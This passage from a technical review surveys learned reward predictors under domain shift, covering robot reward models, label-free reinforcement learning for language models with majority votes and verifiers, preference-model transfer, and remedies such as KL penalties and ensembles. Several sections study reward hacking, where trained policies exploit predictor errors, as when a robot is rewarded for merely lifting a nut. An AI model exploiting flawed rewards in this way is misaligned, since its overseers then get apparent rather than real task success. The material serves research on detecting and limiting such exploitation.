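- a successful video and a copy in which part of the action runs backwards, as though the robot were undoing its progress.

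Robometer also learns from successful demonstrations to predict progress and completion at each frame. For instance, the correct progress value halfway through a demonstration is 0.5. When used as a reward predictor, Robometer takes only one video and returns these two estimates.

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 976 new recordings from three institutions. The recordings covered six kinds of body, including human hands, and three of the six were absent from the training data. The test used Kendall's τ to measure how well each predictor's final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64, which means it put 82 per cent of pairs in the right order if there were no ties, and the smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50. Robometer's method scored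 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data, so the larger data set seems to account for more of the advantage than the method does.

A version that learned only to predict progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons, without any recordings of failures, raised the score to 0.54, and adding the failures raised it to 0.64. Another common measure, the correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time in successful videos, stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 for all three versions, so a developer who looked only at that correlation would have missed the improvement.

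In online learning on a real arm, Robometer supplied the rewards, and its output also determined when an attempt counted as a success. Success rose from 20 to 85 per cent in at most 45 minutes. On a two-stage task, where Robometer also controlled the switch to the second stage, success rose from 20 to 70 per cent, while training on RoboReward left it at 20 per cent. Liang and colleagues report that the policy learned to stop moving the wrong object, whereas in the drawer experiment the same predictor reinforced a similar mistake.

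### What general predictors still miss

The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, by a different team (Liang and colleagues), includes a benchmark for distinguishing real progress from the signs that usually accompany it. Its 1,117 videos show learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of real robot, so the failures are natural. Annotators marked when each part of a task was achieved, when it was lost again, and whether each camera showed enough to judge the attempt.

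The best of the 27 predictors rank whole attempts well. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora-Rewarder, a specialized model with 27 billion parameters, each gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt at a task in at least three quarters of cases. A random choice would have picked that attempt less than half the time. The 10% of attempts that Robometer or RoboReward scored highest contained about twice as many complete successes as a random 10%.

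They did much worse at detecting lost progress within an attempt, such as a dropped object. The table shows results for several predictors, each given a single camera view. The last row is a control that ignores the video and outputs only the elapsed time.

| Predictor | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking of final results (τ) | Losses noticed | Reported losses that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
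| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| Elapsed time only | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | none reported |

GPT-6.1 Sol was usually right when it reported a loss, but it missed three quarters of the losses. Flora-Rewarder detected more of them, but it also raised many false alarms. About nine in ten of the changes in the test were gains, so a predictor that reported losses at random would be right about 10 per cent of the time. Most of the specialized models did not do much better than that. They were better at detecting when a robot undid something it had already achieved, and Robometer caught more than half of these cases.

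The control beats every predictor on the first measure because progress and time increase together in a successful demonstration, so a score that rises with time looks perfect. This correlation between score and time is widely used to evaluate reward predictors, but Liang and colleagues found that it had little relation to how well the specialized models detected losses.

More than a third of the single camera views in the benchmark showed too little to judge the task fully, for example because the gripper hid the object, and none of the predictors can indicate when this happens. When two images showed nothing relevant to the task, most predictors that compare pairs of images still predicted progress. Adding cameras helped the models designed to combine several views, so better views can partly compensate for this weakness.

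### Selecting attempts and training on scores

Liang and colleagues conclude that the accuracy a reward predictor needs depends on how strongly its scores are optimized. To choose the best of several recorded attempts or filter a data set, a predictor only has to rank whole attempts roughly correctly, which the best predictors already do. To stop a robot when something goes wrong, it must also detect failures as they happen. Training a policy on a score for every step is the most demanding use, because training will push the policy toward situations where the score rises without real progress. They judge that no predictor they tested is good enough for monitoring or for this kind of training.

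Their benchmark contains no policy training, so the last step of the argument rests on other work, mainly the drawer experiment. That step also seems at odds with the large improvements that RoboReward and Robometer produced on real arms, but those improvements came from short training runs on four tasks, with 20 test trials for each policy. RoboReward's came from training with one score per attempt, the setting in which these predictors are most reliable. The results show that an imperfect predictor can be useful for a while, but not for how long.

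Robometer has worked as a data filter, a use that demands less of a reward predictor than reinforcement learning does. From unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot, a set-up absent from its training data, it selected the 100 segments most relevant to an instruction. Over two tasks, policies fine-tuned on these segments succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as those trained on the best competing selection. A bad selection wastes only one segment, because the policy has no chance to produce more like it, as it can in reinforcement learning.

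### Fitting a general predictor to a new task

A general predictor can improve substantially when fine-tuned on labels from the new domain. Fine-tuning Robometer on a separate collection of about 11,000 robot failures and corrections raised its ranking score on that collection from 0.44 to about 0.80. Robometer's base vision-language model reached only 0.10 after the same fine-tuning, so Robometer's earlier training on comparisons evidently contributed something that the new labels alone did not. But few people who want to deploy a robot in a new place have thousands of labelled attempts.

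Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, use as few as three demonstrations. They were responding to a particularly clear case of overoptimization. A simulated robot had to fit a nut over a peg, and an unmodified vision-language model predicted from video whether it had succeeded. The model often predicted success when the robot had only picked up the nut. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose but the robot never succeeded, so stopping training early would not have helped.

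Their method, Demo2Reward, leaves the predictor's weights unchanged and rewrites the instruction it receives:

1. Cut each demonstration off at every step. Three demonstrations of 100 steps give 300 clips, and a person's labels show which of them end in success.
2. Have the predictor judge the clips using the current instruction.
3. Show some of its mistakes to a second vision-language model, which proposes a new instruction.
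4. Keep the new instruction if it scores higher on the clips, and repeat for 100 rounds.

The score in the last step is

share of failures judged correctly + 0.01 × share of successes judged correctly

Because successes have a small weight, the score depends mainly on avoiding false positives. On a task of moving a can into a bin, the predictor recognized every success with the original instruction, but it also marked 26.1 per cent of unfinished clips as successes. With the optimized instruction, it had no false positives but recognized only 68.8 per cent of successes. The formula gives the optimized instruction a score of 1.007, against 0.749 for the original. An instruction that made the predictor reject everything would score 1.000, and the search sometimes gets stuck there. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run the search several times from different starting points, with two different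 models proposing instructions.

Some of the resulting instructions are odd; one called a blue stick red, apparently because that matched how the predictor interpreted the image. Policies trained with the new instructions still did better on simulated tasks than those trained with the original ones. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, they succeeded about as often as policies trained with a hand-written success test. The real-arm result comes from three training runs.

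The same experiments included RoboReward without any adaptation. On four simulated tasks, no policy trained with its rewards succeeded. The tasks were hard, since even policies trained with the true reward peaked at success rates of only about 60 to 80 per cent. But RoboReward had been trained on videos of real robots, and the failure suggests that broad training on real scenes may not carry over to simulated ones.

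The clips come from successful demonstrations, so every negative example shows a successful attempt cut off before the task is finished. These examples cannot teach the predictor to reject a robot that completes the task with the wrong object. RoboReward's clipped videos have the same limitation, which its relabelled instructions partly address. Gumbsch and colleagues also warn that the optimized instruction may fit the few demonstrations too closely and fail if the lighting or camera changes before training begins, which would mean recording the demonstrations again.

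### Training on edited images

A reward predictor in a new domain has to ignore changes that do not affect the task and react to those that do. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) teaches a predictor to do this using copies of successful episodes altered with an image editor. Harmless edits add a distracting object, change the background, recolour something irrelevant or partly block the view. Harmful edits put the wrong object in the gripper, empty the gripper, replace the target or show the robot still holding an object it should have released.

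A frame 60 per cent of the way through a successful episode has a progress value of 0.6. A harmless edit leaves the value at 0.6, and a harmful one changes it to −0.6. Under this rule, if a robot picks up the wrong object and carries it towards the goal, its predicted progress falls from perhaps −0.4 to −0.8 as it gets closer. The size of a negative value is a convention and does not measure how bad the failure is.

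The predictor compares two moments and estimates the change in progress between them as a fraction of the change still possible in that direction. An increase from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, covers half of the remaining distance to 1. The predictor can also take earlier frames from the same attempt as input, which helps when a task involves repeating an action, because a robot that has inserted a block twice may look exactly like one that has inserted it three times.

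Xu and colleagues tested the two additions separately on three tasks in the RoboTwin simulator and on a pair of real robot arms that had to insert the same block four times in a row.

| Reward used to train the policy | Success in RoboTwin | Real insertions out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward only, longer training | 85.8% | 48 |
| True reward and basic predictor | 72.2% | 46 |
| With history | 75.1% | 67 |
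| With edited images | 80.6% | 50 |
| With both | 86.8% | 71 |

The edited images helped more in simulation, and the history mattered most for the repeated insertions. With both, the policy in RoboTwin needed less than a third as much training to match the one trained on true reward alone. Xu and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smaller differences may be noise. Some of the episodes they edited also came from RoboTwin, so it is a weaker test of transfer than a new simulator would be.

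The survey's benchmark independently tested a preview version of this predictor. With a single camera view, the 4-billion-parameter model detected 52 per cent of losses, more than Robometer or Flora-Rewarder, but only 16 per cent of the losses it reported were real. With additional cameras, these figures rose to 57 and 22 per cent.

All the policies in the table also received the true reward. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 adds its predictions through potential-based shaping, so their errors cannot change which policy is best. This protection depends on the true reward. When the potential is zero at the start and end of every episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to zero for every policy, so all policies would score the same without the true reward. In a target domain where nobody can measure success, the predictor would have to supply the reward, and the policy could again exploit its errors.

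## Language models trained on questions without known answers

When the policy is a language model, the source domain is a set of questions with known answers, and the target domain is a set of questions without known answers. The reward predictor is either a verifier, which predicts whether a proposed solution is correct, or a preference model, which predicts how much people would like an answer.

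### Majority vote as a reward

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), introduced by Zuo and colleagues in 2025, trains a language model without labels or a reward predictor. The model answers each question many times, and TTRL treats the most common final answer as correct. Responses with that answer earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. This works if the correct answer is usually more common than any single wrong answer. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 46 to 56 per cent on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. Accuracy is the share of correct responses over 32 attempts at each problem.

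The vote can also be wrong. Suppose 18 of 32 responses share a wrong answer, 10 give the correct one and 4 give other wrong answers. The mean reward is 18/32, or 0.5625, and the standard deviation is 0.496. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the 18 wrong responses an advantage of

(1 − 0.5625) / 0.496 ≈ +0.88

and the other 14, including all the correct ones, an advantage of

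(0 − 0.5625) / 0.496 ≈ −1.13

The update makes the wrong answer more likely, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. If 29 of 32 responses share the wrong answer, each gets an advantage of only +0.32, but the other three each get −3.11, so any correct response among them becomes much less likely. Once all 32 agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from the question.

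Shen and colleagues found signs of this in their own runs. The share of AMC23 problems that Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts fell from 90 per cent before TTRL to 77.5 per cent after it. After TTRL, a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 50 per cent of the problems correctly at least once and had an accuracy of 49.5 per cent, so it solved half of them almost every time and never solved the rest.

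The share of correct rewards can be high despite this problem. If 5 of 32 responses share a wrong answer and the other 27 are wrong in different ways, the 27 are correctly marked wrong, so 84 per cent of the rewards are correct. But the 5 responses marked right are all wrong. When Shen and colleagues ran TTRL on MATH500, a standard set of competition problems, about 94 per cent of the rewards were correct throughout training. By the end, 82 per cent of the errors were false positives, meaning wrong answers that were rewarded.

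### How TRUER corrects the vote

TRUER keeps the vote but has a verifier check the result. The verifier, which Shen and colleagues call a rectifier, is a language model with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. It trains on source questions with known answers and then stays frozen.

A verifier that always agreed with the majority would be right most of the time and useless for this purpose. The training therefore emphasizes cases where the vote and the truth disagree. A language model first answers each source question many times, which gives four kinds of solution. This table shows the numbers for the MATH500 experiment:

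| Kind of solution | Number | Weight of each in training |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, correct | 1,621 | 0.28 |
| Most common answer, wrong | 440 | 3.11 |
| Less common answer, correct | 153 | 8.94 |
| Less common answer, wrong | 1,434 | 0.32 |

Wrong majorities and correct minorities are 16 per cent of the solutions but carry three quarters of the total weight. The rectifier sees the question, the solution and its final answer, but not how many other responses agreed. It writes a short justification and a score s from 0 to 9. With c equal to 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, its own training reward is

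1 − 2(s/9 − c)²

minus 0.1 if the justification contradicts the score. A wrong solution earns the rectifier 1 for a score of 0, about 0.6 for a score of 4 and −1 for a score of 9, so confident mistakes are the most costly.

On the target questions, TRUER repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes 32 solutions, and TRUER groups those with equivalent answers.
2. The frozen rectifier reads one solution from the largest group. A score of 5 or more accepts that group's answer.
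3. If it rejects the answer, it reads one solution from the second-largest group and applies the same rule.
4. If it accepts neither, TRUER abstains and every response gets a reward of 0.
5. GRPO updates the policy.

TRUER also abstains if a tie leaves the ranking unclear or the rectifier's verdict on the leading answer is unreadable. When it abstains, every response gets an advantage of zero, so only the KL penalty contributes to the update for that question.

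In the example with 18 wrong and 10 correct responses, suppose the rectifier rejects the leading answer and accepts the correct one. The mean reward falls to 10/32, the standard deviation is 0.464, and the advantages change as follows:

| Responses | Number | Advantage with majority vote | Advantage with TRUER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, wrong | 18 | +0.88 | −0.67 |
| Correct answer | 10 | −1.13 | +1.48 |
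| Other wrong answers | 4 | −1.13 | −0.67 |

For example, one MATH500 problem asks for the smallest integer at which √(x − 1)/(x − 2) is defined. The answer is 1, but the model often gave 3. The rectifier rejected 3 and accepted 1 on three occasions, after which 1 became the majority answer. At the end, 24 of 32 responses were correct, whereas the model trained on the plain vote answered 3 every time. On another problem, the rectifier rejected the wrong answer 2 but gave the highest possible score to 1, which was also wrong. None of the 32 responses had given the correct answer, 501.

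TRUER rarely switched to a second answer. In the MATH500 run, the policy worked on questions 2,880 times. TRUER corrected wrong votes mostly by withholding the reward, which it did in 357 cases, and replaced a wrong vote with the correct answer in 48. It also withheld the reward from 99 correct votes and accepted 25 wrong second answers. Compared with the plain vote on the same responses, TRUER reduced false positives by 73 per cent but roughly doubled the number of correct responses that earned no reward.

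### How much the source labels helped

TRUER had higher accuracy than plain TTRL in all nine combinations of policy, rectifier and target questions that Shen and colleagues tested. The next table shows four of these combinations, all with the larger rectifier. The last column is for a policy that trained on the target questions with their true answers.

| Policy and target questions | Rectifier trained on | Correct rewards, vote → TRUER | Accuracy, vote | Accuracy, TRUER | Accuracy, true reward |
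|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | Other MATH500 questions | 95.5% → 96.4% | 69.6% | 70.5% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC23 | AMC 2024 | 74.8% → 89.2% | 56.1% | 59.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME24 | AIME 2025 | 61.4% → 88.3% | 20.2% | 24.8% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC23 | MATH500 | 61.5% → 89.5% | 49.5% | 60.2% | 88.2% |

For Qwen3-1.7B on AMC23, TRUER closed 38.5 per cent of the gap between the plain vote and the true reward. Two more training runs with different random seeds gave somewhat larger gains over the plain vote (5.8 and 4.8 points).

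Little of that gain seems to come from the source labels. The policy reached 59.4 per cent with the trained 4-billion-parameter rectifier and 59.2 per cent with the same model untrained. Plain TTRL reached 59.1 per cent when it ran for as many GPU-hours as TRUER. Training did cut the share of the TTRL policy's wrong answers that the rectifier accepted, from 52 per cent to 18. On AIME24, a harder set of 30 problems, training the larger rectifier added 1.8 points to the policy's accuracy and training the smaller one added 2.5. An untrained small rectifier did worse than the vote alone. Each of these comparisons rests on one run and at most 40 questions, which is too few to measure differences of a point or two.

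All the scores come from the questions the policy was trained on. This is a fair test if the goal is to answer those questions, but it doesn't show whether the model became better at mathematics. With the true reward, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 12 to 88 per cent on AMC23 after about 30 passes through the same 40 problems, and it had probably memorized many of the answers. The true-reward column is therefore a questionable measure of how much a model could learn from a perfect verifier.

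Most of the domain shifts are also small. Either the rectifier is trained on one year's competition and checks answers from another year's, or the source and target questions come from the same collection. The shift is somewhat larger in the Llama test on AMC23, where the rectifier was trained only on MATH500 questions. TRUER gained 10.8 points over the vote in that test. It still led TTRL by 12.7 points when both ran equally long, but the 95 per cent interval for that difference is −2 to 28.

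Shen and colleagues also used the rectifier after training, to choose among 32 responses to each question. With this selection step, the plain TTRL policies did about as well as the TRUER policies, which were ahead in three of six comparisons, behind in two and tied in one. A user who can generate and check 32 responses per question may gain little from also training the policy on the corrected rewards.

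### Selecting actions in unfamiliar tasks

Wang and colleagues had argued that, in robotics, a reward predictor should transfer to a new domain better than a policy. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for language models that act in text environments. The tasks included buying a product on a simulated shopping site (WebShop), doing household chores (ALFWorld) and running science experiments (SciWorld).

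Xia and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter policy on one of these three tasks at a time and tested it on all three. Separately, they trained a reward model on one task at a time and used it to choose the best of five attempts. The table shows the change in score in points.

| Trained on | Tested on | Fine-tuned policy | Fine-tuned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | WebShop | +3.6 | +9.0 |
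| WebShop | ALFWorld | −34.3 | +5.7 |
| WebShop | SciWorld | −44.4 | +16.3 |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | −8.4 | −2.1 |
| ALFWorld | ALFWorld | +36.5 | +7.0 |
| ALFWorld | SciWorld | −33.2 | −0.1 |
| SciWorld | WebShop | −42.7 | 0.0 |
| SciWorld | ALFWorld | −35.1 | +4.8 |
| SciWorld | SciWorld | +20.9 | +14.4 |

On unfamiliar tasks, the fine-tuned policies lost 33 points on average, while the reward models gained 4. Xia and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a policy makes the actions in its training data more likely and all others less likely, whereas learning to predict a score is less sensitive to the exact actions.

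The comparison favours the reward model because choosing among five attempts does not change the policy. At worst, a bad reward model picks the worst of the original policy's five attempts, whereas a fine-tuned policy can stop using the right kind of action. The results support using a transferred reward model for selection, but Xia and colleagues did not train any policy on its scores.

The full system trained one reward model on all three tasks. A policy explored each task in a branching tree of attempts, and the reward model learned to predict the value of each state, defined as the average final score of the attempts that passed through it. Using the reward model to choose among five attempts by the original policy raised the average score over nine tasks from 52.7 to 61.5. On the six tasks absent from the reward model's training, the unweighted average rose from 47.0 to 56.7. Five of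 the six improved, but PDDL, a planning task, fell from 37.7 to 33.3. When an untrained language model chose among the attempts instead, the overall average was 52.1, so making five attempts did not help without a good way to choose among them.

The same reward model, trained on states reached by an 8-billion-parameter model, also raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter model by 12.6 points. The larger model presumably behaves differently, so the reward model still worked after at least some change in policy.

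### Training on predictions from another subject

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that ran the drawer experiment, did train policies on predicted rewards in *MemReward*. They assume that true answers are available for 20 per cent of the training questions. The initial policy answers those questions, and its responses form a graph with a node for each question, each piece of reasoning and each final answer. They link each new question to the seven most similar labelled questions. A graph neural network, which updates each node using information from its neighbours, then predicts whether each new response is correct.

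During fine-tuning with GRPO, responses to labelled questions get the true reward. All other responses get a reward of 1 if the frozen network gives them more than a 50 per cent chance of being correct, and 0 otherwise. On ten benchmarks in mathematics, general questions and programming, the average scores were:

| Rewards used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards on 20% of questions, the rest unused | 62.7 | 75.7 |
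| True rewards on 20%, language-model verifier on the rest | 63.3 | 75.7 |
| True rewards on 20%, MemReward on the rest | 68.1 | 77.0 |
| True rewards on all questions | 70.5 | 79.1 |

The labelled and unlabelled questions came from the same data sets, so there was no domain shift. A robustness test also suggests that the accuracy of the predictions explains only part of the improvement. With the smaller model, Luo and colleagues flipped each predicted reward with a probability of 50 per cent, making the rewards no more informative than a coin toss. The average score fell only from 68.1 to 67.1, still 4.4 points above training on the labelled questions alone, so about four fifths of the gain did not depend on the predictions. Flipping 90 per cent of the rewards lowered the score to 47.1.

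Luo and colleagues credit the true rewards on the other questions with keeping training on course. It is still surprising that coin tosses did better than the language-model verifier, which had learned from the same labels. This may be because the verifier's errors were systematic and the coin tosses' were not. Luo and colleagues did not test this, and they list systematic bias and exploitation of the predictor among their open questions.

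The frozen network's accuracy did not decline as the policy changed. It was 74.9 per cent in the first third of training, 76.1 in the second and 77.3 in the last. All three figures are below the 83.8 per cent it reached on a separate test set.

To test transfer between subjects, Luo and colleagues trained the network only on general questions, then used it to fine-tune the policy on mathematics. The network judged 84.4 per cent of the mathematical responses correctly, and they report that the policy's average score rose from 77.4 to 80.8. When they instead trained the network on mathematics and fine-tuned the policy on general questions, the network judged 82.5 per cent of responses correctly and the policy's score rose from 74.0 to 76.8.

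These accuracies are less impressive than they look. The precision and recall that Luo and colleagues give for their validation data imply that only about 24 per cent of the initial policy's responses were correct, so a predictor that rejected every response would have been right about 76 per cent of the time.

The two subjects also overlap. One "general" question is how many days 12 pints of juice will last someone who drinks 3 cups a day, and two of its seven closest matches are arithmetic problems. If the policy also received true rewards for a fifth of the target questions, as in the main experiments, the gains would not show how well the transferred predictor works alone.

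### When the preferences change too

People disagree about what makes an answer helpful, whereas the correctness of a proof doesn't depend on who reads it. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how well preference models transfer between data sets meant to capture the same quality. Three of the data sets concern helpfulness and three concern harmlessness.

The study also covers cases where good labels are scarce. A small "weak" reward model trains on half of a data set with its original labels, then labels the other half for a larger "strong" model. The next table shows how often models trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness data set, picked the preferred of two answers. Guessing would be right half the time.

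| Model and training labels | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model, original labels | 74.0% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| 8B model, labels from the 1B model | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
| 8B model, labels from the 1B model, anchored | 77.6% | 71.8% | 61.2% |
| 8B model, original labels | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B model trained on the tested data set instead | 79.3% | 77.3% | 72.6% |

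The larger model outperformed its small teacher in its training domain, but on Anthropic Helpful it was barely better than guessing. "Anchored" means that the model was penalized for moving its internal representation of an answer away from that of the original language model. Anchoring considerably improved the result on Anthropic Helpful, but it made the same transfer slightly worse with a different family of models.

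Better labels would not have solved the problem. Even with the original labels, the 8B model scored 11.7 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than one trained on that dataset. This gap averaged 5.2 points across all the transfers in the study. Using the weak model's labels widened the average gap by 1.2 points without anchoring and by 0.2 points with anchoring.

Some of the loss may be impossible to remove without labels from the target. If the judges in two data sets want different things, the true reward differs between them, and even a perfect predictor of one will be wrong about the other. Preferred answers average 389 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Labeling procedures also differ, with UltraFeedback's labels based on ratings by GPT-4 and Anthropic's on human choices between two answers.

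Le and colleagues tested the predictors without training a policy. When the models chose the best of four answers on UltraFeedback, anchoring raised the share of correct choices by an average of 2.2 percentage points.

The desired answer can also differ between users. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, wrote four answers to each of 1,097 questions in different styles, then rewrote the question so that only one style fitted. For instance, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery needs a different answer from a request to explain it to teenagers at a workshop. The best of 24 reward models scored the fitting answer higher in 70 per cent of pairs, but scored it highest of all four only 49 per cent of the time. This study did not train policies either.

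### Policies trained on transferred preferences

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained policies on learned rewards and tested them in a new domain. Their largest shift was from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news articles. They trained the reward model on people's choices between Reddit summaries. Before reinforcement learning, the policies learned to imitate example summaries from Reddit, from the news or from both. Each policy's score was how often GPT-5-nano chose its news summary over the human-written one.

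| Examples imitated first | Llama-3.1-8B before GRPO | Llama-3.1-8B after GRPO | OLMo-3-7B before GRPO | OLMo-3-7B after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 36.1% | 58.8% | 39.0% | 42.8% |
| Reddit and news | 57.3% | 60.7% | 40.4% | 55.9% |
| News only | 54.9% | 63.1% | 38.2% | 52.1% |

Training with the Reddit reward improved the news summaries in all six cases. This is the clearest evidence among these studies that a policy can benefit from a preference model trained in another domain. However, Karouzos and colleagues describe this stage as preference optimization on source data, which suggests that the policies were trained on Reddit posts. If so, the experiment shows that what a policy learns from the reward carries over to news. In PRFT, by contrast, the frozen predictor has to score the policy's attempts in the target domain.

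The benefit did not extend to the other tasks. A reward model trained on answers to engineering questions lowered OLMo's win rate on cooking questions by 3 to 6 points, depending on which examples OLMo had imitated first. In one of these cases, the win rate on cooking questions fell from 66.2 to 60.2 per cent, while the rate on engineering questions rose only from 62.3 to 62.6 per cent.

In a safety test, the reward model learned from responses to requests about cybercrime, and the target domain was requests about violence. After GRPO, 39.5 per cent of Llama's responses to requests about violence were safe, about the same as before. Only 43.9 per cent of its responses about cybercrime were safe, so the training had also failed in the source domain and the result is weak evidence about transfer.

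Karouzos and colleagues compared these results with those from training on labels that a larger language model made for the target domain. The larger model answered each target question, and its answer was marked as better than the original human one. A reward model trained on such pairs for the violent requests raised the share of safe responses to 95.6 per cent. For news summaries, simply imitating the larger model raised Llama's win rate to 83.4 per cent, and a tenth of the examples worked as well. Imitating the same model's summaries of Reddit posts gave only 44.2 per cent on news, so most of the benefit came from having examples in the target domain.

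The high win rates did not reflect how far policies trained on the larger model's summaries had copied its habits and lost variety. About 10 per cent of their news summaries followed a template that began "The article discusses" and went on to what the author argues or advises, compared with about 0.2 per cent of the human summaries. A measure of how much 16 Llama summaries of the same article differed in meaning was 0.46 for a policy that had imitated Reddit summaries, but about 0.08 for policies trained directly on the larger model's examples. Policies trained with reinforcement learning on a reward model built from those examples kept more variety, at 0.22 with PPO and 0.25 with GRPO.

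## Methods that limit the effect of reward error

Most remedies for reward error are meant for policies that gradually move away from the predictor's training data. After a change of domain, the predictor's inputs already differ from that data at the first step, so several of these remedies are less well justified.

### KL penalties

The most common remedy subtracts a penalty from the quantity that training maximizes:

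average predicted reward − β × (KL divergence from the initial policy)

A larger β keeps the fine-tuned policy closer to the initial one. Ackermann and colleagues say the main purpose of this is to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. This assumes that the reward model is most reliable on the initial policy's behaviour.

In a target domain, the initial policy is the zero-shot policy, which fine-tuning is supposed to repair. Suppose training changes only how often the policy succeeds, and leaves its successful attempts and its failed attempts otherwise as they were. The KL divergence per episode needed to reach 90 per cent success is then:

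| Initial success rate | KL divergence needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 |
| 10% | 1.76 |
| 1% | 3.82 |

A limit of 0.37 would let the first policy reach 90 per cent but stop the second at about 43 per cent, even with a perfect predictor. The more a domain shift has damaged the policy, the lighter the penalty has to be, and a lighter penalty gives the policy more room to exploit prediction errors.

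The penalty also treats a success and a false positive alike if they have the same score. Suppose both score 1 and other failures score 0. For a policy with no false positives, raising success from 10 to 90 per cent requires a β of about 0.23, which multiplies the odds of success by 81. If a policy instead starts with 1 per cent successes and 10 per cent false positives, the same β gives 8 per cent successes and 83 per cent false positives.

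In *CriticHack*, wrong-drawer failures became more common at every checkpoint as the KL divergence grew, so gentler optimization would only have delayed them. A strong KL penalty can also reduce performance when the domain stays the same. On a summarization task, Ackermann and colleagues got a higher gold reward from PPO by tuning the penalty weight β than by using the default of 0.05, and all the other values they tried were lower.

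Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that caution before fine-tuning can backfire. They trained a language model on preference data with three strengths of KL restraint, then trained each version further on mathematics questions, using reward models trained on general preferences. Their measure of cumulative damage rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as the initial restraint increased.

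This evidence is weak because it comes from only three settings, and the more restrained versions also had a stronger penalty in the second stage. The measure also divides by the initial reward, which can be close to zero, and in one run the gap between predicted and true reward reached minus 3 million. Sahoo and colleagues explain the result by arguing that restraint narrows the range of answers, but the three versions had almost the same entropy when the second stage began.

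### Early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as early stopping. Both methods keep the policy close to the initial policy, which is a problem when the initial policy is bad. Early stopping also needs a signal for when to stop, which the predicted reward cannot provide.

Developers could rehearse the shift in the source domain by holding out some textures or questions, fine-tuning on predicted reward there, and recording the KL divergence at which the true reward peaks. This assumes that the real shift resembles the rehearsed one.

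### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of predictors trained separately, for instance from different random starting weights or on different samples of the data. Where they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so a pessimistic rule lowers the score. Two common rules subtract the standard deviation from the mean or take the lowest prediction. Suppose four predictors score three options:

| Option | Predictions | Mean | Mean minus one standard deviation | Lowest |
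|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

The mean ranks A above B, while both pessimistic rules prefer B. Choosing B is right if the fourth predictor has detected a real problem with A, but bad if it has made an error on the image. If C is actually a failure with a true reward of 0, then all four predictors have made the same mistake. Their disagreement is zero, and every rule picks C.

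*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2024) tested ensembles of reward models on language models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes this work and a related study by Eisenstein and colleagues. Ensembles often reduced overoptimization but did not remove errors that all their members shared. Members that already differed before reward training were more useful than members that differed only in that training.

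A domain shift makes shared errors more likely. If four networks were all trained on the same clean images from a simulator, glare from a real lamp may raise all their scores.

### How much an ensemble is worth

If J predictors have errors of equal variance with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance as much as this number of independent predictors would:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

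Afrin and Shihab found that four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors, at which even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones.

They also prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone. Suppose all the predictors rate an answer 0.3 too high. The scores would be the same if the answer were 0.3 better and the predictors were right, so telling the two cases apart requires measuring the true reward.

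In an experiment on 120 mathematics questions, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each and five reward models scored them. Ranking the answers by mean score selected a correct one for 10.0 per cent of the questions. Ranking them by lowest score and ranking them with a penalty for disagreement each gave 10.8 per cent, a difference well within the noise. A perfect judge would have reached 36.7 per cent, because the other questions had no correct answer among the 32. Using five models together helped slightly, beating single models by 2.8 percentage points when averaged over all possible choices of members.

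### Greedy and pessimistic policies

Pessimism can also be based on how rare an action was in the data. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compare the two approaches for single decisions, such as choosing one answer to a question. A greedy policy takes the action with the highest predicted reward. A pessimistic policy maximizes

average predicted reward − γ√(C − 1)

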